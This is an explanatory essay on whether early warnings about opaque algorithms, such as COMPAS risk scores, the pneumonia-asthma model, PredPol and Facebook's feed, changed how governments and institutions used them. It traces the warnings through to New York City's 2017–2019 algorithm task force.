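# Did early warnings about black-box AI change how it is used in policing, healthcare and news ranking?

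## What makes a system opaque, and how to tell whether a warning had an effect

An AI system is opaque, or a black box, when the people who use it or are affected by it cannot see the reasons for its outputs. Between about 2015 and 2017, researchers and journalists warned that such systems were entering policing, medicine and news ranking. Police departments were buying predictive policing software, which uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Hospitals were adopting clinical decision support software, which gives staff predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Social media platforms used recommender systems to choose and order what each user saw. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, recommended that core public agencies stop using black boxes. Governments later wrote rules, and some agencies dropped their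 systems while others kept theirs. It is harder to tell whether the warnings had much influence on these decisions than whether they were right.

### Written rules and learned models

Many of the disputed systems produce a risk score, a number estimating how likely a person or place is to have some outcome, such as an arrest or an illness. The simplest way to produce one is to write a points formula. The Los Angeles Police Department used its own points formula to rank people. Suppose a committee at another police department wants to identify who in its city is likely to be involved in a shooting. It assigns three points for each violent arrest in the past two years, two for being on probation and one for being under 25, and tells officers to watch anyone who reaches six. A 22-year-old on probation with one violent arrest gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and goes on the list. The weights may be foolish,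 but a judge or a reporter can ask the committee why it chose them.

A program sets the weights of a learned model, rather than a person. The department gives the program several years of records in which the outcome is already known. The program starts from arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome for each record, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this until the error stops falling. A modest neural network, one common kind of learned model, might combine 200 facts about each person into 250 intermediate sums, a step that alone takes 200 × 250 = 50,000 weights. The network then puts each sum through a function in which doubling the input doesn't double the output, and combines the results into one score. As a result, probation doesn't add a fixed number of points. It might raise one man's score a good deal and lower another's, depending on the other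 199 facts.

Models become opaque because of their size and the way their parts interact, not simply because they learn from data. If the department had limited the program to a weighted sum of the committee's three facts, it would have learned three weights that fit on an index card.

### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

If the department keeps its points formula secret, the 22-year-old can find out at most that he is on the list. If it publishes the formula, he can calculate his own score and check for mistakes. For example, if his probation ended last spring, his score should be 4, and he could take the discrepancy to a lawyer. Publication fixes secrecy, but getting an agency to publish can be hard. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* points out that even a technically transparent system can remain legally and politically opaque, because agencies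 often buy such systems in secret and freedom-of-information laws do not directly cover the private companies that sell them.

Now suppose the neural network put him on the list, and the department publishes everything, including all 50,000 weights. He can recompute his score and confirm that it is, say, 0.71, but he still cannot tell what put him on the list. Publication would still be of some use, since a statistician could run the model on thousands of invented people and look for patterns, but complexity calls for other remedies. The department could switch to a model small enough to read. It could submit to an algorithmic audit, in which someone other than the team that runs a system examines its data, workings or results. Or it could add a second program that generates an explanation for each score, though this remedy has many critics. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on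 the global politics of AI governance, describes such after-the-fact explanations as open to manipulation and, when organisations use them to comply with rules, legally fragile. According to the paper, the opacity of large models is intrinsic to their mathematics and "not merely a product of secrecy or inadequate documentation".

Poor documentation can make even the index-card formula opaque. Suppose the department has published it, and the man's sum comes to 4, but the list has him at 6. To understand his score, he would need to know which version of the formula ran in March, when someone last updated the probation field, and whether anyone ever checked if people with six points were in fact involved in more shootings. If nobody recorded these things, a court order for disclosure will not help. The agency or its supplier has to keep the records from the start, so a rule against this kind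 of opacity must apply before the system goes into use.

Three-part divisions of opacity usually draw on a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, whose types are deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who don't), and the opacity of machine learning at scale. The division above replaces technical illiteracy with missing records because a law can order an agency to keep records, while illiteracy is a trait of the reader and accompanies every other kind of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which adapts Burrell's division to AI governance, also has no separate type for illiteracy. It splits illiteracy between two other types, one of which concerns reviewers with more to review than they can handle. Its example is the US Food and Drug Administration, with more than 1,250 devices, where disclosure solves only part of the problem.

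*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper mainly about soldiers, takes from Burrell the point that opacity can lie in the user as well as in the system, since software that is understandable in principle may still be a black box to someone without the training to question it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when it affects only users, and notes that any use of data science in decisions can produce it, with or without AI. Such opacity can be widespread. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new algorithm in Arkansas cut the home-care hours of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When one of them objected, no one in the state could explain the cut.

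### The ladder of deployment constraints

A deployment constraint is anything that stops, delays or conditions the use of a system. Much of the policy governments have produced does none of these. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector*, a global study of the first wave of algorithmic accountability policies, found policies ranging from legally binding commitments to high-level principles and voluntary guidelines. An agency can read a set of principles, agree with them and carry on as before, so the ladder below leaves out principles and ranks the other measures roughly from weakest to strongest.

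| Constraint | What it requires | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish that the system exists, or listed facts about it | Use any system it is willing to describe |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Complete a structured questionnaire or report on likely effects before use | Go ahead despite a bad result, unless the rule forbids it |
| Algorithmic audit | Let outsiders examine data, workings or results | Keep the system running while it disputes the findings |
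| Procurement condition | Buy only from suppliers that accept the public body's terms | Use any system whose supplier signs |
| Required approval | Wait for a regulator or council to say yes | Use whatever gets through |
| Withdrawal or pause | Stop using one system | Buy a different one |
| Ban | Stop using every system of a given kind, including future ones | Use a kind that the ban does not name |

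The order reflects how much freedom each measure leaves on paper. In practice, a disclosure rule backed by fines may well change more than an unenforced ban. Cost also matters. Johnson and colleagues found that new rules banning a specific type of algorithm take far less time and money than persuading a court to apply an existing law. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over a benefits algorithm. The bans that Johnson and colleagues studied all applied to using a system and let companies keep developing it, which affects what happens after a withdrawal.

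### The five-step test

To say that a warning changed how an opaque system is used is to make five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The warning reached the person or body with the power to decide. The evidence is a citation in an official document, such as a hearing transcript, a committee report or the preamble to a rule.
2. A decision followed. Here the thing to read is the text itself: whom it binds, from what date and with what exemptions.
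3. Somebody carried the decision out. This takes compliance counts, meaning how many agencies owed a report and how many filed one.
4. Use changed. Usage figures settle this, for example how many people a department scored, or how many hospitals had the software switched on, before and after.
5. The change would not have happened anyway. This takes a comparison with rival explanations.

Warnings fail at the first step more often than the people who issue them believe, and a citation shows only that someone received the warning. Meyer, De Franco and Otto study warnings of violent conflict in other countries. They ask why foreign-policy makers notice and largely accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others, and they treat this as a problem of persuasion. Gender Shades, an audit of how the accuracy of commercial facial recognition varied with race and gender, got through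 two steps. It persuaded people, or at least gave them something to cite. According to Johnson and colleagues, many organisations referred to it when they later imposed moratoria on selling or using the technology.

The third and fourth steps are easy to confuse because an agency can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing the form and still use the system exactly as before. Compliance counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many agencies the rule covered, and that number is often unknown. If 40 agencies file a report, the compliance rate could be 80% or 8%, depending on whether 50 or 500 had a system to report.

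### Why a rule that follows a warning may owe nothing to it

Most claims of influence become hard to defend at the fifth step. A rule may follow a warning because a scandal prompted both, or because officials were already drafting the rule before the warning. A department may drop a criticized tool because it ran out of money.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) has the best count of the competing reasons. It covers 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most frequent factor was official doubt about whether the system worked, in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society was a factor in 26, critical media investigation in 24, legal action in 19, and official concern about privacy, fairness or bias in 13. Including less common factors, the total is 147, or about 2.4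 per system, so the typical cancellation had more than one cause. One factor may also have led to another, as when an agency begins to doubt a tool because a journalist published its error rate. In other cases, the agency may have decided the tool was useless months before critics objected.

These numbers probably overstate the critics' influence. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents and news, mostly in 2020, so they were unlikely to find tools that agencies had dropped quietly. Policing and law also accounted for 32 of the 61 systems, and half of those involved decisions to stop using facial recognition. Only one system came from health, and news feeds were excluded because the study covered government systems.

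Political scientists judge single cases using process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for telling evidence in the sequence of events. David Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for such evidence, and an episode in Oregon shows how they work. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a tool for predicting child maltreatment, the state's human services department decided to halt its four-year-old pilot. A US senator had asked the department about racial bias right after the story.

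The claim that the story caused the decision must first pass a hoop test: if the story came after the decision, the claim is false. The story came first, but that proves little, because everything else that went wrong in those four years also came before the decision. The senator's questions are a straw in the wind, meaning they make the claim only a bit more plausible. A smoking gun would be an internal email giving the story as the reason. Finding one would strongly support the claim, while failing to find one would weaken it only somewhat, because officials seldom write such things down. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. It might take that email together with papers showing that the department had been about to extend the pilot. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, cautions that evidence this good is rarely available in practice.

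A 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends Bayesian tools, which replace pass-or-fail tests with degrees of support. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the warning mattered by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the warning mattered divided by its probability if the warning did not. In an invented example, a council that acted on a warning might cite it in its resolution 80% of the time, and a council that had already made up its mind might do so 40% of the time to look respectable. The citation then has a ratio of 2 and moves even odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. An internal email might turn up in 10% of the cases where the warning mattered and 0.5% of those where it did not, which gives a ratio of 20 and moves even odds to 95%. The absence of such an email has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.995, about 0.9, and moves even odds only to about 47%. The addendum also notes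 that rival explanations need not exclude each other. A warning may have supplied the argument for a decision that a tight budget had already made attractive.

Officials' and companies' accounts of their own motives deserve some suspicion. Johnson and colleagues looked at 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, 24 of which ended with the algorithm being abandoned. They picked cases for variety and good documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Relatively few owners explained their decision. Those that did often named the harm the algorithm had done, but the researchers suspect that unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts, also played a part. That seems right, because an organisation that drops an expensive and disappointing system has good reason to present the decision as a matter of principle.

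### When the name goes and the practice stays

Use of one product can fall to zero while the practice continues. PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would occur, is the standard example. After the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Palo Alto also dropped its contract, but public records requests showed that dozens of US cities still had one, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property, and as of 2024 it still maintained versions of the algorithms. Johnson and colleagues, who report this history, count a product as abandoned if at least one customer has dropped it, so PredPol is among their 24 abandoned products. By that measure a warning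 can succeed even if most customers stay. The fourth step therefore has to track the practice, which here means whether officers still patrol where software sends them, whatever the software is called.

Johnson and colleagues also found that, in most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm already in use, the owner let its past decisions stand. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not re-examine the CVs an algorithm had rejected, and agencies did not reopen the child welfare investigations they had closed.

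The five-step test can also miss warnings that did have an effect, and this error is harder to correct. Half of the 61 systems that Redden and colleagues found were already in use when governments stopped them, and another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition. Only three systems ended while an agency was still investigating or developing them. Some of that gap must exist because early abandonments are harder to find. If a police chief reads a critical article and so never asks a vendor for a quote, there is no contract, decision or usage figure to examine.

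## The warnings of 2015 to 2017 and the evidence behind them

Academics and journalists issued most of the warnings, and their concerns differed. Some objected to companies keeping their formulas secret. Others worried about models that nobody could interpret even with access to every weight. One of the best-known studies of police software examined an algorithm that its makers had published; the problem was in the crime records.

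### Secret scores

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale criticized secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about finance, search engines and the trade in personal data. Much of the secrecy he described was deliberate. Companies hid their methods behind trade secret law, confidentiality agreements and needless complication, while collecting more and more information about everyone else. He proposed "qualified transparency", which would let regulators and other trusted reviewers see how a system worked without revealing it to competitors.

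Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, made a similar argument to a wider audience in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She criticized models that were opaque, widely used and damaging to the people they scored, including PredPol, sentencing risk scores and a formula for rating teachers in Washington, D.C. She wanted outsiders to audit such models. Both books relied heavily on other people's research and reporting, and a newsroom produced the best new evidence about a single secret score.

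In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a risk score that courts and corrections departments in several US states used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions. Shortly before ProPublica published its investigation, Northpointe gave it the basics of the formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

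The reporters got round this by studying the outputs. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the defendants scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and were left with 7,214 people they could follow for two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

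| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of higher scorers rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had marked as higher risk. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people to whom COMPAS had given a low score, and this rate was higher for white defendants.

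Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. It argued that defendants with higher scores should be about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and in Broward County they were (last row of the table). Statisticians call this predictive parity.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. The score correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

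FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups and *p* is not, FPR has to differ.

A hypothetical example has two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 people reoffend, and in group B 400 do. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, including 200 who do not reoffend, which is 40% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In group B it flags 400 people, including 160 who do not reoffend, which is 27% of the 600 non-reoffenders.

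The designer could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by flagging 80 more members who would not reoffend, but then only half of the people flagged in group B would reoffend, and a judge would have reason to read the same score differently for each group. The designer could instead keep the score 60% reliable and flag 360 of group B's reoffenders rather than 240, but the score would then miss 10% of reoffenders in group B and 40% in group A. In the Broward data, the reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable.

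Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They required that, in each group, 30% of people given a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups among reoffenders, and the same in both groups among non-reoffenders. Scores can meet all these conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and can come close only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a judge estimating risk by instinct faces the same conflict.

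According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's reporters applied the two-year cutoff inconsistently and kept reoffenders they should have dropped from the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A harder problem is that a new arrest is only a rough measure of a new crime. If police watch one group more closely, its measured reoffending rate will be too high, and neither side's figures can correct for that.

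This whole argument could be made without seeing inside COMPAS. Publishing the formula would not have resolved the conflict between the two measures, and the formula was probably not very complicated. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well. The secrecy mattered more to individual defendants, who had to respond to a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

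### Loomis and the warning labels

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included COMPAS bar charts that showed him at high risk on all three scales, along with a caution that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge cited the assessment anyway when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not check the assessment's accuracy because its method was a trade secret.

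The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could verify the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could argue that the score was wrong. Checking the answers can catch mistakes in the inputs, but it does not show a defendant how much each answer counted. Because the method was secret, Loomis and the state could not settle even a basic disagreement about how COMPAS used gender. The court accepted the use of gender, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

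The court did attach conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, nor as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold the weights;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
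- some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

A further caution says that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

The ruling came about seven weeks after ProPublica's story and cited its Broward analysis, so the court knew of the warning. How much the warning changed is less clear, because the state corrections department had already told judges not to base the severity of a sentence on the scores, and the court also cited earlier academic criticism and other state studies. ProPublica's most likely contribution was to the ruling's caution about race. Loomis himself gained nothing, because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. On the ladder of constraints, the ruling's warnings count as disclosure to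 the judge, and its limits on use depend on judges describing their own reasoning honestly.

### The pneumonia model that liked asthma

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the project. The usual measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset a neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. On a second dataset the neural network scored only about 0.02 higher.

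The project nevertheless rejected the network because of a rule found in a different model. One team had trained a system that produced readable if-then rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to decide who needed a hospital bed, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

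The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received quicker care, the network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. Nobody could check this by reading the weights, so the project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma error, but as a single negative weight that a researcher could change by hand.

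Caruana and colleagues then tried to regain the accuracy while keeping the model readable. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which draws a curve for each fact about the patient and a few charts for pairs of facts, then adds up their values. The total is the log odds, which can be converted into a probability. Suppose a typical patient starts at −2.2, or about 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35 and a very high fever adds 1, which brings the total to −0.85, or 30%. If the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure, unlike the others), the estimate drops to 24%. A doctor who sees that the chart wrongly shows asthma lowering the risk can delete that term, which returns the estimate to 30%.

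On the second dataset, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, this model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular but hard-to-read method. The readable model also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s team had missed, rating chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the old network had also learned such errors about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rules about either.

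This is the best evidence for the warning about complexity, because it identifies a dangerous error and shows how reading the model exposed it. But Caruana and colleagues cautioned that their curves show correlations, not causes, and that a doctor still has to guess why a curve bends. They could not explain a jump in risk at age 86. Their second model, which predicted hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient but is unlikely to read them all.

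### Deep Patient

By 2017 the methods had become much harder to interpret. That April, Knight (2017) gave the example of Deep Patient, a program built at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Deep Patient* that they had trained the program on the records of about 700,000 people and tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases.

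The program learned by corrupting part of each patient's history and adjusting a network until it could restore the original. To do this, the network had to compress each history into a set of numbers that captured which diagnoses, drugs and test results tend to occur together. Three stacked layers of this kind produced a summary of the patient from which another model could predict disease. The numbers in the summary have no names such as "age" or "fever", so there is no asthma line for a doctor to find and delete.

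Deep Patient seemed to predict schizophrenia, which psychiatrists find hard to do, but it gave no indication of how. Joel Dudley, who led the team, told Knight that they could build such models without knowing how the models worked. This is weaker evidence than the asthma rule, because it showed that a prediction came without reasons, not that it was wrong. The published tests used past records, and the worry was about what might happen if hospitals began to act on such predictions.

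### A published algorithm and skewed records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac could test PredPol in *To predict and serve?* (2016), published in the statistics magazine *Significance*, because the company had described its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each day it predicted a crime rate for every square on a map and flagged the squares with the highest predicted rates for extra patrols.

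Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the Oakland police. For comparison, they estimated drug use without police data by building an artificial population that matched the city's demographics and assigning drug use to it from a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but recorded arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. They ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 and found that it would have subjected black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

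In their second experiment, they assumed that police following the forecasts would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and they fed those extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm then assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being in the flagged squares. In an invented example, two blocks have identical drug use, but last week's records show 10 crimes on one and 9 on the other. Patrols go to the first block and find 12 the next week, while the second still shows 9, so the gap triples even though residents' behavior hasn't changed.

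Lum answered the main objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. One objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. That was true, but she and Isaac had chosen drugs because a health survey offered an independent measure, which hardly exists for burglary. Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied that most use takes place indoors and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where users live. Both answers are reasonable, but the first doesn't show that the Oakland effect would be as large for burglary. Victims report most burglaries themselves, so patrols may skew burglary records less than drug records.

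The study was also a simulation for a city that did not use the product. Motherboard reported that the Oakland police had considered PredPol and turned it down, and The Markup (2021) notes that the 2016 work did not involve real PredPol predictions. Two years after the study, PredPol's founders reported from Los Angeles data that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. Even if correct, that finding is compatible with Lum and Isaac's, since human analysts often worked from the same records. Only later audits of actual deployments showed what the software did in practice.

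Lum and Isaac complained of "black-box machinery" that lets a police chief avoid justifying decisions. Yet publishing the algorithm had allowed outsiders to find the problem without preventing it. Lum wrote that any reasonable model trained on the same data would have made similar predictions, so fixing the problem required better data or a different use of it.

### Facebook in 2016

Outsiders had the least evidence about news ranking. Facebook kept its formula secret, the models were large and changed often, and every user saw a different feed. Outsiders also could not request the results from a public body such as a sheriff's office. In a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm chose what they saw.

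Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic published the main large study in *Science* in 2015. They examined 10.1 million American users who had listed their politics on their profiles, and estimated that ranking reduced the news users saw from the opposing side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. They concluded that users' own choices limited their exposure more. Independent researchers could not rerun the analysis.

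The disputes of 2016 did not supply the missing evidence. In May *Gizmodo* quoted former contractors who said that colleagues had kept conservative stories out of Trending Topics, a box of headlines separate from Facebook's main feed. Facebook denied any systematic bias, and a Senate committee chairman demanded an explanation. The complaint was about human editors. In August, after this criticism, Facebook dismissed the editors and relied more heavily on software. Within days the box was promoting a false story about a Fox News presenter.

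After the November election, the debate turned to Facebook's news feed. *BuzzFeed News* found that in the last three months of the campaign, the 20 most popular false election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, against 7.4 million for the top 20 stories from major news sites. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false news had influenced the result. The count could not settle whether it had, because engagement is weak evidence of how many people believed a story and does not show how much ranking contributed to its spread. In her book, O'Neil had declined to class Facebook's algorithm as a "weapon of math destruction" because she had no evidence that the company was using it to do harm, though she thought the potential for abuse was vast.

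### What AI Now asked for

The most sweeping demand came in October 2017, in the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017). Its first recommendation was that core public agencies "should no longer use “black box” AI and algorithmic systems".

The recommendation lists "those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare, and education" as examples of core agencies. Police departments and courts clearly qualify, and public hospitals presumably do, but the private hospitals and insurers that provide much of American healthcare do not, and neither does Facebook.

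The recommendation covers a wide and somewhat unclear range of systems: "the unreviewed or unvalidated use of pre-trained models", systems licensed from vendors and processes that agencies create themselves. If "unreviewed or unvalidated" applies only to pre-trained models, the recommendation covers every system licensed from a vendor, however well tested. If it applies to the whole list, an agency could keep any system that someone had checked. The second reading fits better with what comes next.

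Under the final sentence, agencies should at least open such systems to "public auditing, testing, and review" and hold them to standards of accountability. This is much weaker than the ban in the opening. A neural network that nobody can explain would meet the minimum as long as outsiders could test it. COMPAS would have met part of it in Florida, where the law let reporters obtain the scores. The recommendation does not specify whether auditors also need the formula, who should do the auditing, or by what deadline.

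The institute's evidence mixed the different kinds of opacity. AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, which introduced the report, cited COMPAS, a successful lawsuit by Texas teachers over a secret evaluation formula, and the pneumonia case. It described the last as "an AI system used to triage pneumonia patients", but according to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients and held them back. The developers had therefore imposed a constraint on themselves some twenty years before AI Now asked for one. The institute also pointed to a bill on algorithmic transparency that New York City Council was then considering, and the bill became the first real test of the institute's demand.

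### The case against requiring explanations

Sixteen days after Knight's article, the same magazine published the opposite view in *Deep learning is a black box, but health care won't mind* (Brouillette, 2017), which reported on algorithms that identify skin cancers. Supporters of such tools noted that medicine had never insisted on knowing why something works. Doctors prescribe aspirin and lithium because patients who take them do better. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation, and there is still no settled account of how lithium treats bipolar disorder.

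Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said in June 2017 that human explanations are not very reliable either. Psychologists have found that people often decide first and construct their reasons afterwards, and a machine trained to give explanations might do the same. He suggested looking for bias in a system's decisions over time, which is roughly what ProPublica had done. In a debate at a leading machine learning conference that December, Caruana argued that interpretability is necessary. Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research group, disagreed, arguing that thorough testing gives people better grounds for trust.

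The dissenters had a strong point that insisting on readable models could reduce accuracy. On the first pneumonia dataset, choosing logistic regression meant ranking a pair of patients correctly 77 times in 100 instead of 86. If a hospital acted on the less accurate rankings, some patients might die because it had chosen a model people could read. Caruana and colleagues' newer model seems to make this trade-off unnecessary in many cases where the data consist of named facts such as age and temperature. It is less useful for a photograph of a mole, because the raw data are thousands of pixels that have no meaning individually.

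But the asthma rule shows a problem with relying on test scores. Asthmatics in the test records had also gone to intensive care and survived, so a model that called them low-risk would have scored better. Without reading the model, researchers could have found the mistake only through a trial in which doctors acted on its predictions, which would have put patients in danger. Reading the model was an easy way to catch the error before anyone ran such a trial. Drugs like lithium had been proven in controlled trials, but Deep Patient had not been through one. Researchers did not properly test whether explanations also help doctors at the bedside until later.

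The two camps were closer than their headlines suggest. AI Now also compared algorithms to new drugs, and its stated minimum was testing and review, without requiring that anyone be able to explain an output. The main difficulty was finding something reliable to test predictions against. A dermatologist can compare a prediction with a biopsy, but a police department would normally have to test its forecasts against its own crime records, which Lum and Isaac had just shown to be a poor guide to where drug crime happens.

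## The first rules for government algorithms, 2017 to 2020

New York City was the first to try to regulate government algorithms. In August 2017, two months before the AI Now Institute asked public agencies to stop using black-box systems, Bronx council member James Vacca introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies used. It would have required agencies to publish on their websites the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or police people, and to let anyone enter data and see the results.

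The dates in New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), the official file on the bill, rule out the institute's recommendation as the bill's origin. ProPublica's COMPAS investigation came early enough, and Vacca told ProPublica that it had inspired him. He may have overstated its influence because he was speaking to the outlet that published it, but his statement is still unusually direct evidence that a warning reached someone who could act on it.

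Under the draft's source-code requirement, an agency could have published all its code without making its scores any easier to understand. The source code of a learned model shows how the program trains and applies its weights, but the weights themselves are usually stored in a separate file. The draft's self-testing clause was probably the better idea. A lawyer could have changed one answer at a time and seen how the score changed, without the public records that ProPublica had needed to study COMPAS.

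City officials objected that publishing code would help hackers and people trying to game the systems. In December the council passed a bill that dropped both demands and instead called for a task force to make recommendations. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018.

### New York's task force

The law called for advice on six subjects, including how a person could get an explanation of a decision and how the city could tell whether a system treated some groups worse than others. The city didn't have to follow the advice, or disclose anything that was proprietary or would interfere with a police investigation.

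Mayor Bill de Blasio convened the group in May 2018. Its 20 members included AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker and a police department official, and all three chairs were city officials. The law covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help people make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) complained in its final report that this definition could include a clerk adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Members debated other definitions for months but never agreed on one.

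The group's members also had very little to look at. In April 2019, two of them, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the city council that the city had not given the group details of the systems its agencies used (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). By the end of the group's work, after officials had worked out a procedure for legal review, members had seen four examples, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

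The report, published in November 2019, recommended a central office to guide agencies, decide which systems needed attention first and take questions from the public. Members disagreed about whether the office should have enforcement powers, so the report left those powers out. One of the 13 considerations for setting priorities was how easily someone could explain a system.

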